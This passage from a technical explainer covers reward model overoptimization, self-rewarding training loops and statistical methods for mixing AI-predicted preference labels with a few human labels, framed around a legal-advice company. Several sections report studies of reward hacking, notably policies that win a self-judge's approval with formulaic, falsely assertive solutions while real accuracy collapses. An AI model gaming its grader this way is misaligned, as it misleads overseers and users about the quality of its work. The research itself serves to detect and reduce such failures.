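A wrong score does little damage until it is used. When the company trains a policy against its reward model, training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not lawyers would like it. The reward model scores long, confident answers too highly, so they become more common. Overoptimization begins this way, and the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

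Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to carefully measure this effect, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against the smaller models, using best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large one.

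They describe how far a policy has moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to responses. With d as the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-N: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later decline. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 64 responses gives d = 1.78 and a true reward of 1.15. The true reward peaks at 1.25, when N is about 1,400. By N = 60,000, the largest value in the study, it has fallen to 1.16, almost the same as with 64 responses, while the smaller reward model's own score would still be rising.

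Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the true reward at a given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

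Their analysis also shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero. The expected true reward of a response with score s is then

s × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, a response with a score of 3 has an expected true reward of 2. High scores overstate the true reward, but choosing higher-scoring responses still increases it on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why the true reward eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies leaving the range of the training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

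In the experiment, the large model both supplied the labels and defined the truth. For the legal company, the student's judgments can differ from the chat teacher's, which already differ from the lawyers'. A policy could therefore score well by the teacher's standard throughout training while getting worse by the lawyers' standard from the first step. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

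Their calculation for repeated retraining also assumes that the labels come from the people whose preferences matter. Under simplifying assumptions, replacing the reward model k times with one trained on fresh labels adds βd log k to the final true reward. Fresh labels from the chat teacher would keep the student close to the teacher as the policy changes, but they would not remove the teacher's own bias.

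### What researchers have measured since

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

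Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026. In their simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and the gain over the starting policy has an upper limit:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and gives no information about the rest. If a fraction a of all responses suits a given prompt, at most about 2aM of the compared responses suit it, and the policy can at best pick the one with the highest true reward. If true rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of that response grows with the square root of the logarithm of 2aM.

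In the experiments, the best true reward followed this rule closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while M itself explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for that model. Even so, returns clearly diminish, since √(log M) grows by only 40% when M grows 500-fold.

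Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log M, because a smaller K wastes information in the labels and a larger one risks overoptimization. They tested the rule by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed policy, without training a new one. For the legal company, M would count labels from the chat teacher, so the formula would limit the gain as measured by the teacher's preferences. A million predicted labels would not justify moving the policy further if lawyers disagree with them.

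### Rewards that a model makes for itself

A policy can also grade its own answers during training, without a reward model. Recent studies of this use math problems because researchers can check the answers and see when the grades are wrong. The studies show the feedback between a model's confidence and its errors, but not how a trained reward model would behave.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examine methods in which a policy answers the same question many times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. They propose three measures of what goes wrong:

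noise = average difference between the reward given and the correct reward

coupling = 1 − average difference between the reward given and the reward the policy's own answers would produce

skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − (share of correct answers / share of wrong answers)

Suppose a policy gives 16 answers to a question. Ten share the same wrong result, four are right and two are wrong in other ways. Majority voting rewards the ten instead of the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.875. If only six had shared the wrong result, with four still right, 10 rewards would be wrong and the noise would be 0.625. When the most common result is wrong, more agreement on it makes more of the rewards wrong. Coupling is 1 in both cases, because the rewards depend entirely on the policy's own votes.

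Skew is meaningful only when measured over many questions. If 60% of answers are correct, random mistakes would cause 1.5 times as much under-reward as over-reward. If the ratio of under-reward to over-reward were 0.5 instead, the skew would be −1, meaning that the errors lean toward rewarding wrong answers.

To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and with enough noise, training collapsed. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

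Their remedy is to train two policies on different questions and use the policies' pooled answers to set the rewards. Each policy writes eight answers per question, where a single policy would write 16, and the developers merge the two policies at the end. The reward blends the majority vote with each answer's frequency, giving the vote more weight when the policies are confident. The table shows results on six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

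| Source of rewards | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency of each answer | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best earlier method without true answers | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Two policies together | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Pooling closed most of the gap to training on true answers. But every method without true answers lowered the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts. These methods seem to make a model more consistent at problems it already solved sometimes, while it loses some that it solved rarely. The judge did far worse than the votes. This is discouraging for the legal company, because legal advice has no short final answer to count votes on.

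In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics problems, using its judgment of its own solutions as the reward. After solving a problem, the model received its solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as when the reward was based on the true answers.

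When training continued well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. They repeated the final answer or included a claim that it was the only logical conclusion, and the judge accepted them. Keeping the judge fixed made little difference in the shorter runs, and with two other fixed judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. So a policy can exploit a judge even if the judge doesn't change during training.

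Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four different models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, whose pooled policies trained steadily. The most likely explanation is that the two groups pooled different things. Tan and colleagues' policies each solved the problem and voted on the result, so persuasive wording could not win votes. Rentschler and Roberts's judges read a finished solution, and the same empty phrases made most of their verdicts more favorable. A panel of judges reading legal answers is closer to Rentschler and Roberts's setup.

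Giving the judge true answers worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. A small amount of outside information can therefore largely preserve accuracy, at least when that information is certain. A lawyer's preference between two answers is less definite than the solution to an arithmetic problem, so the same percentages may not be enough.

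### Collapse with a reliable grader

A collapse during training doesn't prove that the grader was at fault. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming, with an automatic code grader rewarding each program that passed. The study trained no reward model, and the policy didn't grade its own programs. The pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps but still fell almost to zero by step 200.

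That was a single run, but Lin found the same rise and fall across repeated shorter runs. In chains of ten 20-step runs, each starting where the last ended, the 7-billion-parameter model finished each run an average of about 17 points below its peak. A more stable training algorithm raised the final pass rate but didn't change that drop. Lin raised the average final pass rate from 11.8% to 22.2% by carrying forward the best version from each run and stopping the next one soon after the previous peak. Lin concludes that continued optimization narrows the policy to a few brittle patterns until it loses general coding skill.

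*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. It attributes self-confirming loops to weak feedback. Reliable feedback does prevent a policy from earning rewards for wrong answers, but Lin's results suggest that it doesn't make long training safe.

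The two kinds of collapse affect the reward differently. In Lin's experiment, passing the tests was the reward, so the reward fell together with performance. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the reward kept rising. A legal company watching only its reward model's scores could catch the first kind, but the second would look like progress until a lawyer read the answers.

### Are stable labels correct?

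ConsistRM, a method from Liang and colleagues, trains a reward model on its own labels. A pair's earlier labels count toward its next one, so a label that has stayed the same is hard to change. The method works if correct labels are more stable than wrong ones.

Suppose 70% of labels are correct, and 90% of the correct ones stay the same from round to round. If only 30% of the wrong labels stay the same, then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or about 88%, of the stable labels are correct. If bias causes the wrong labels and 95% of them stay the same, the share is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.285), or about 69%, which is just below the 70% for all labels, so stability is slight evidence against a label.

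Random variation was a problem for the model in the experiments. When it trained on the current majority vote alone, its score on one benchmark fell from 78.8 to 74.2, which Liang and colleagues attribute to growing bias in the majority-vote labels late in training. With ConsistRM, the score rose to 79.1. ConsistRM also reduced position bias. When a 4-billion-parameter version had to choose the right response in both orders to score a point, ConsistRM raised its average on two benchmarks from 59.9 to 65.2. Training on human labels raised it to 61.3.

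One of their examples resembles the tenant's question. A user asks whether "the NHI", a national health insurance system, works from the top down or the bottom up. One response is that this varies by country, and the other is a definite answer based on the assumption that the user means Taiwan. The model preferred the definite answer before training, but afterwards it preferred the qualified one, which matches the human label. The researchers selected this single example, but it shows that training a model on its own labels doesn't always make it prefer the more confident answer.

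Liang and colleagues had already removed from the training data any pair that the model judged correctly every time, so any remaining pair with eight identical verdicts in that test was one the model got wrong. The experiment therefore can't measure how often a unanimous label is correct in ordinary data.

When the model makes the same error every time, all its verdicts get the same basic reward, so training doesn't push it to reverse them. A company could look for some of these errors by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order or length of the answers, and checking whether the label changes, but it would need to know which features to test.

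### Preference for its own output

A grader may also favor responses because they resemble what it would have written. This would matter most where people still do better work than models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On tasks like these, a grader that favored a model's output over an employee's would often be choosing the worse work.

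Revision offers indirect evidence of such a preference. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which revising a draft mostly improved its fluency and style. The revisions moved the text toward the model's usual way of writing more than they corrected the draft's errors.

For the legal company, the risk depends on who wrote the two responses. If a lawyer wrote one and the policy wrote the other, a judge from the same model family as the policy may choose the policy's answer even when the lawyer's is better. The reward model would then learn to score the lawyer's answer lower, and training would move the policy further from the best example the company has. If the policy wrote both, the judge's bias toward its own family's outputs can't favor either author, although it may still favor the more typical answer.

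## What the first human labels are used for

When lawyers start comparing answers, they produce only dozens or hundreds of labels at first. These are too few to train a good reward model alone, but they are the first direct evidence of what lawyers prefer. The company can use them to measure the teacher's accuracy, to correct its confidence estimates, or to replace the predicted labels most likely to be wrong. It can't safely use the same label for all three, because testing a model on labels that helped train or adjust it overstates the model's accuracy.

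### Measuring the teacher

To measure accuracy, the company draws pairs at random from those the teacher labels. Lawyers pick the winners without seeing the teacher's choices, and the company counts how often the two agree. If the teacher's true accuracy is a, the result from n labels will fall within this margin of a about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

| Labels | Margin at 70% accuracy, in points |
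|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 |
| 100 | ±9.0 |
| 400 | ±4.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. With 100 labels, the company can distinguish a teacher that is right on 70% of pairs from one that guesses at random, but not from one that is right on 75%.

The company can compare two teachers more precisely by testing both on the same pairs. Suppose that on 400 pairs both teachers are right on 65%, only the chat reward model is right on another 5%, and only the judge is right on another 10%. The judge leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points. Testing each teacher on a separate sample of 400 would take twice as many labels and give a margin of 6.2 points.

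Overall accuracy can conceal label bias, so the company should also check which kinds of pairs were mislabeled. In the earlier example of 1,000 legal pairs, the chat reward model was right on 80% of ordinary pairs but only 10% of those that set a long, confident answer against a short, qualified one. A random sample of 100 would contain about 30 pairs of the second kind, about 27 of them labeled wrongly. The difference between 80% and 10% is far larger than the margins of error, even for groups this small. To find it, someone has to think of splitting the sample by length, and reading the 41 or so errors is probably the easiest way to get the idea.

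Lawyers also disagree with each other. Suppose four lawyers in five favor the better answer in every pair. A perfect teacher would match a single lawyer's label on only 80% of pairs, and a teacher that matches 70% would be picking the majority's answer on about 83%. The company can estimate this effect by having two lawyers label some of the same pairs. In this example, they would agree on 68%. Some pairs have no clear winner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports repeatedly finding pairs too ambiguous or subjective for trained annotators to choose confidently.

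The sample has to be random because the measured accuracy applies only to pairs like those in it. It has to stay out of training because a model can memorize the winners and score well without learning anything about other pairs. Using the sample to choose between models also inflates the measured accuracy, though less severely. If ten versions of a student are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 77% on 100 labels by luck. A developer who tunes a confidence threshold on one set of labels therefore needs a second set to measure the result.

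### Correcting the teacher's confidence

The same comparison can show whether the teacher's confidence is justified. Suppose the chat reward model is right on only 65% of the legal pairs where it is about 80% confident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every score difference by one constant, chosen to minimize loss on the human labels. Here a score difference of 1.4 should give 65% instead of 80%, so the constant is about 2.26. With a threshold of 80%, only pairs where the model's original confidence was about 96% or more would now pass.

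A set of 100 labels is enough to estimate about one constant. If the company sorted the labels into ten confidence levels and corrected each level separately, each would have about ten labels and a margin of error of 28 percentage points.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which response wins, so the tenant's pair would keep its wrong label, but with less confidence. A separate correction for each kind of pair can change the winner. If the model is right on only 10% of pairs where one response is longer and the other is more cautious, the company can reverse the model's labels on those pairs. In the example, this would raise overall accuracy from 59% to 83%. The company should check a correction this drastic on fresh human labels.

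### Every user as a small new domain

Training a personalized reward model raises the legal company's problem for every user, since each has their own preferences and has made only a few comparisons. *PerSPL*, a method from October 2026, adds predicted labels for responses in a pool that all users share. Nobody has rated these responses, and each is the only one to its prompt, so the model has to label each one good or bad for a particular user instead of comparing it with another.

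Training on pairs doesn't prepare a reward model to judge responses to different prompts against a single cutoff. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. The model has ranked both pairs correctly, and its loss is the same for each. But the preferred response that scores 1 is far below the rejected response that scores 100, so any single cutoff between good and bad will misjudge at least one of the four responses.

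PerSPL deals with this by score centering, which adds a penalty to the loss on each labeled pair:

penalty = 0.01 × ((r(W) + r(L)) / 2)²

The penalty pulls the average of each pair's two scores toward zero without directly affecting the difference between them. If it centered the scores fully, both pairs in the example would have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and a cutoff of zero would separate the winners from the losers.

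The next step is to convert scores into probabilities for each user. PerSPL takes the scores of all the responses in the user's labeled pairs, marks the preferred ones 1 and the rejected ones 0, and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. This is called isotonic regression. Suppose a user has compared three pairs, and the model ordered one of them wrongly:

| Score | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
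|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by the user | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle responses would make the curve fall, so the method averages them. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, an unrated response that scores 0.7 gets the label "good" and one that scores −0.8 gets "bad". Another user's curve may give either response the opposite label. A response that scores 0 has a probability of 0.5, so the method leaves it out.

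The reward model then trains on both the labeled pairs and these predicted labels, and the cycle repeats. The curve is likely to be overconfident because PerSPL fits it to pairs the model has already trained on, whose scores are probably better separated than those of new responses. Holding some pairs back from training would avoid this, but a user with ten labeled pairs has few to spare.

The table shows accuracy for new users, whose comparisons were not used in the main training. The unadapted model is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. PerSPL also uses this model's internal features.

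| Dataset | Labeled pairs per new user | Unadapted model | Best earlier method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 9 | 82.4 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10 | 67.4 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 81.0 |

A few labels can thus noticeably improve a reward model for one person. PerSPL needs so few because it keeps the large model's features fixed and learns only two to five weights for each new user. The users in the first two datasets are simulated, while the last two datasets have real users but only 19 or 20 new ones each. In a harder version of HelpSteer2, going from 10 to 50 pairs per new user raised accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

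Most of the improvement over the unadapted model comes from the human labels. The PerSPL experiments tested the effect of adding predicted labels, with and without centering, in four settings. For users in the main training, predicted labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centering and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centering. Centering alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. For new users, predicted labels with centering raised accuracy by 0 to 0.6 points. The gain for all users was smaller when the unrated responses came from unfamiliar models.

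It is less clear that centering works by making the predicted labels more accurate. On HelpSteer2, centering raised the share of correct labels among the most confident tenth of candidates by 2.2 points. On Reddit, that share fell by an estimated 1.2 points, but the estimate is too uncertain to show a change in either direction.

The legal company's pairs don't need centering, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. Centering would matter if the company wanted to use an archive of lawyers' letters, where each question has only one answer. The company would also need some labels from lawyers first, because it can't fit the curve without them.

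### One cutoff for all responses

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also labels single responses, but uses the same cutoff for all prompts and users. Its method, SSPO, trains a policy directly and scores each response by the policy's average log-probability per token. SSPO uses the labeled pairs to estimate how the scores of winners and losers are distributed, then places the cutoff where it would misclassify the fewest responses. Responses above the cutoff count as winners and all others as losers, so none go unlabeled. Training starts on the labeled pairs and gradually gives more weight to the predicted labels.

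Lee and colleagues support the cutoff with a theorem, but with 611 labeled pairs and 95% certainty, it requires the average winner to score about nine standard deviations above the average loser. If scores are independent and normally distributed, a model that is right on 75% of pairs has a gap of only about one standard deviation. The best cutoff would then label about 68% of single responses correctly, so judging a response alone is harder than comparing two, even when scores are comparable across prompts.

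The method still did well in some tests. With 611 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unlabeled chat answers, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same labeled pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. The method had no such advantage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy (14.8% against 14.9%). With 1,093 labeled medical comparisons, plain DPO had the best length-corrected win rate for one of the two medical models.

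Part of the gain may come from imitating good answers. When asked how to sew on a button, the trained policy gave numbered steps much like those in one of the unlabeled answers. Methods such as DPO had not used the unlabeled answers in preference training. For the legal company, a single cutoff would favor answers to questions that produce predictable wording, whether or not lawyers liked those answers.

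### Choosing which pairs to label

Instead of drawing pairs at random, the company can ask lawyers about the pairs from which the reward model should learn most. This is called active selection. One way to do it is to keep many plausible reward models and look for pairs on which they disagree:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. If two models both give answer A a probability of 0.5, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, because they make the same prediction. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each model's own entropy is 0.47. The gain is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, because a lawyer's label would show which model is closer to the truth.

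Keeping many large reward models takes a lot of computing resources. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead keep one small network and track its uncertainty along 200 directions in the space of its weights. They update that uncertainty after each answer and use it to sample 100 plausible models. They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or navigating a maze, with 8 initial labels and 60 chosen comparisons. A program supplied the labels, including some deliberate errors.

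The method predicted preferences better than three of four alternatives and about as well as the fourth, in far less time. It also did best in a test with no initial labels, which is the legal company's situation. But it did only slightly better with actively selected comparisons than with random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Active selection clearly helped a standard method that trains five separate models. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of real people, active selection didn't improve any method, and none predicted the preferences well.

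Results for language models are similar. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on the policies' own fresh responses, labeled by AI judges. Their active method chose the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest score differences. It improved win rates little or not at all compared with random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures with Gemma-2B, a small, fragile model. With one judge, random selection lowered that model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection barely changed them.

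Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth labeling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information a label gives about the score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one answer is preferred. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.01 when p is 99%. Melikidze and colleagues instead propose selection rules that favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. A near-tie may be informative in theory, but if trained annotators can't choose between the answers either, the label is mostly noise.

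For the legal company, the greater problem with choosing near-ties for labeling is that p comes from the chat reward model. That model's worst errors are on pairs where it gives the long answer a high probability of being preferred, so lawyers would rarely see those pairs if the company selected pairs with p near 0.5.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, keep most of a judge's labels and have people correct the rest. The procedure has five steps:

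1. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written principles.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores the same pairs.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by the score of GPT-4o's winner minus the score of its loser. A high difference means that the reward model agrees with the label.
4. At the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model strongly disagrees, the procedure reverses the labels automatically. People label some of the pairs just above those.
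5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the pairs near the top, and the cycle returns to step 3.

Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of labels on random pairs improved accuracy only marginally. The 89.6% is surprisingly high, since Huang and colleagues reached only 70.5% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons with the original labels, and Le and colleagues reached only 72.6%. The test pairs were probably easier or had cleaner labels, so other developers may not reach the same accuracy.

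In a smaller experiment, the outcome depended a lot on how the human labels were used after collection. Each of the five rounds added human labels for about 1% of the dataset.

| Version | Anthropic comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Five rounds, no human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Human labels added, nothing else changed | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

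The full method counts each human label four times and leaves out many predicted labels from the middle of the ranking, where the predictions are uncertain. Without those two measures, adding human labels barely improved on having none, probably because the predicted labels far outnumbered them. Counting each human label eight times worked less well than four because the reward model started to overfit to them.

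This procedure finds labels that conflict with the judge's usual pattern, so it can miss errors the judge makes consistently. If the judge nearly always favors long legal answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and the wrong labels end up at the top of the ranking, where nobody reviews them. When the judge does pick the short, qualified answer, the reward model may disagree strongly enough that the automatic step reverses a correct label.

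As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top of the ranking before the first round. If they often disagree with the judge, the developer rewrites the judge's instructions. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, so at most ten pairs in 10,000. Ten labels would almost certainly expose a judge that is wrong on half of its most confident pairs. But if it is wrong on a tenth of them, there is about a 35% chance that the ten pairs include no errors, so a legal company should check a few hundred.

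### Why selected labels can't measure accuracy

Pairs chosen because they are doubtful are harder than average. Suppose the teacher is right on 55% of the 400 most doubtful pairs in a set of 1,000 and on 80% of the other 600, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If lawyers label only doubtful pairs, the company will measure about 55%, and labeling more of them won't correct the error. The same labels would distort a calibration curve and make a later student look worse than it is.

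The company can correct for this if it knows each pair's probability of being selected. Suppose it sends each doubtful pair to a lawyer with 20% probability and each confident pair with 5% probability. It can expect 80 labels of doubtful pairs, 44 of them matching the teacher's, and 30 labels of confident pairs, 24 of them matching. The raw accuracy is 68 out of 110, or 62%. Counting each doubtful pair 5 times and each confident pair 20 times gives (220 + 480) / (400 + 600), which is the correct 70%. Bias-corrected training losses use similar weights. Weighting can't help if confident pairs have no chance of being selected, because the sample then contains no evidence about them.

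It is simpler to set the random sample aside first and select only from the remaining pairs. If the company has 1,000 labels, a random sample of 400 gives a margin of error of 4.5 points and leaves 600 for training. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, because active selection gained little over random choice in most of these experiments.

### How few labels a prepared model needs

The remaining labels are more useful if the reward model has already learned to compare responses. In *GRAM*, the predecessor of GRAM-R², Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to write both responses of a pair from the prompt alone, which needs no preference labels. They then trained it on preference labels for the same 400,000 general pairs, and finally on a few labels for the target task.

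With 3,000 labels for summaries, this model was right on 75.6% of test pairs. A reward model trained on all 92,000 labels was right on 77.8%, so about 3% of the labels gave nearly the same accuracy. But the general pairs included summaries, so summarization was not an entirely new domain for the model. A company whose general data contains no comparisons of legal answers will probably need more labels.

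In another experiment, Wang and colleagues skipped the general preference labels and varied only the unlabeled pairs used in the first stage. They then trained every model on 5,000 labels for summaries.

| Unlabeled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general pairs, some of them summaries | 71.6 |
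| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

Unlabeled pairs from the target domain improved performance by 7.3 points more than the same number from other domains. The legal company can prepare its model this way before any lawyer has compared two answers, because the first stage requires only tenants' questions and two responses to each.

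## Combining many predicted labels with few human ones

Once lawyers have labeled a few hundred pairs, the company has to combine those labels with thousands of predicted ones. If it pools them in one training set and gives every label equal weight, the student inherits almost all of the teacher's bias, because the predicted labels heavily outnumber the human ones.

### Why pooling keeps the teacher's bias

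Suppose the company's judge has instructions to prefer short, qualified answers and applies them too strictly. From 10,200 pairs, each with one short and one long answer, lawyers label a random 200 and pick the short answer in 62%. The judge labels the other 10,000 and picks the short answer in 80%. In the pooled set, the short answer wins 124 + 8,000 = 8,124 comparisons, or 79.6%. Another 90,000 predicted labels would bring the figure even closer to 80%.

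For a reward model, pooling gives this loss:

pooled loss = (n × L_n + N × L_N^f) / (n + N)

L_n is the average loss on the n human labels, and L_N^f is the average loss on the N labels predicted by the teacher f. The teacher's labels make up N/(n + N) of the pooled labels, here 98%. Collecting more of both kinds in the same proportion leaves that share unchanged. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) proved in *Doubly Robust Self-Training* that if the teacher is inaccurate, minimizing the pooled loss can produce a model other than the best one, however large both sets are.

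Giving the human labels extra weight helps only partly. Counting each one four times, as Xu and colleagues did, would lower the figure from 79.6% to 78.7%, and counting each one 51 times would lower it only to 70.9%. Zhu and colleagues point out that confidence thresholds don't solve the problem either. *Self-Taught Evaluators* found no clearly best ratio of constructed to human labels. No ratio removes the bias as long as uncorrected predictions have any weight.

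### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

The company can instead have the judge also label the lawyers' 200 pairs. Suppose the judge picks the short answer in 78% of them, while the lawyers picked it in 62%. The judge therefore overstates the preference for short answers by 16 points. Subtracting 16 points from the judge's 80% on the other pairs gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace the idea back to survey sampling in the 1970s. The same correction works on a training loss:

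loss = L_n + λ(L_N^f − L_n^f)

The new term, L_n^f, is the loss on the human-labeled pairs when the teacher's labels replace the human ones. If both sets of pairs are random draws from the same source, L_N^f − L_n^f is zero on average, so the combined loss has the same expected value as L_n alone, however biased the teacher is. The weight λ changes only the random error. In the example, the estimate is 62 + λ(80 − 78), which is 64% when λ is 1.

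How much the correction helps depends on how well the judge predicts individual labels. With the lawyers' 200 labels alone, the margin of error is ±6.7 points. The table shows two ways that the judge could reach the same 78% on those pairs:

| Judge short, lawyer long | Judge long, lawyer short | Margin with λ = 1 | Best λ | Margin with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of pairs | 0% | ±5.1 | 0.78 | ±5.0 |
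| 23% of pairs | 7% | ±7.3 | 0.38 | ±6.4 |

In the second row, the full correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because subtracting its erratic labels adds more noise than it removes. The best λ is

λ = C/σ_f² × N/(N + n)

where C is the covariance between the human and predicted labels and σ_f² is the variance of the predicted labels. The less the two kinds of label vary together, the smaller λ should be. With the best λ, the 200 labels are worth about 360 in the first row and 220 in the second.

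These savings are much smaller than one might expect from 10,000 predicted labels, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. It also describes a result that tuning λ can do worse than using the human labels alone if the two kinds of label are too weakly correlated for the sample size.

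### The doubly robust form

Zhu and colleagues reach almost the same loss from a different starting point. Pooling is equivalent to predicting a label for every pair and then replacing the predictions on the n labeled pairs with human labels. Each replacement has a weight of 1/(n + N), so the replacements have little effect. Zhu and colleagues change that weight to 1/n:

loss = average loss on predicted labels for all pairs + (L_n − L_n^f)

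This is the prediction-powered loss with λ = N/(N + n), or 0.98 in the example. They call it doubly robust because it works well in two opposite cases. If the teacher is perfect, the term in parentheses is zero and the student learns from all n + N labels. If the teacher is useless, the predicted losses cancel as the sets grow, and the human labels determine the result. The method did better than pooling in their tests on image classification and object detection for self-driving cars.

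Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, adapted this loss to preference pairs in a method called DeDPO, first released in February 2026. It trains image generators with DPO, but its loss on each pair has the same form as a reward model's. That loss is linear in the label, so the whole correction fits into a new target for each human-labeled pair:

target = g + (n + N)/n × (z − g)

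Here g is the teacher's predicted probability that A wins, and z is the human label, 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. Pairs without a human label keep g as their target.

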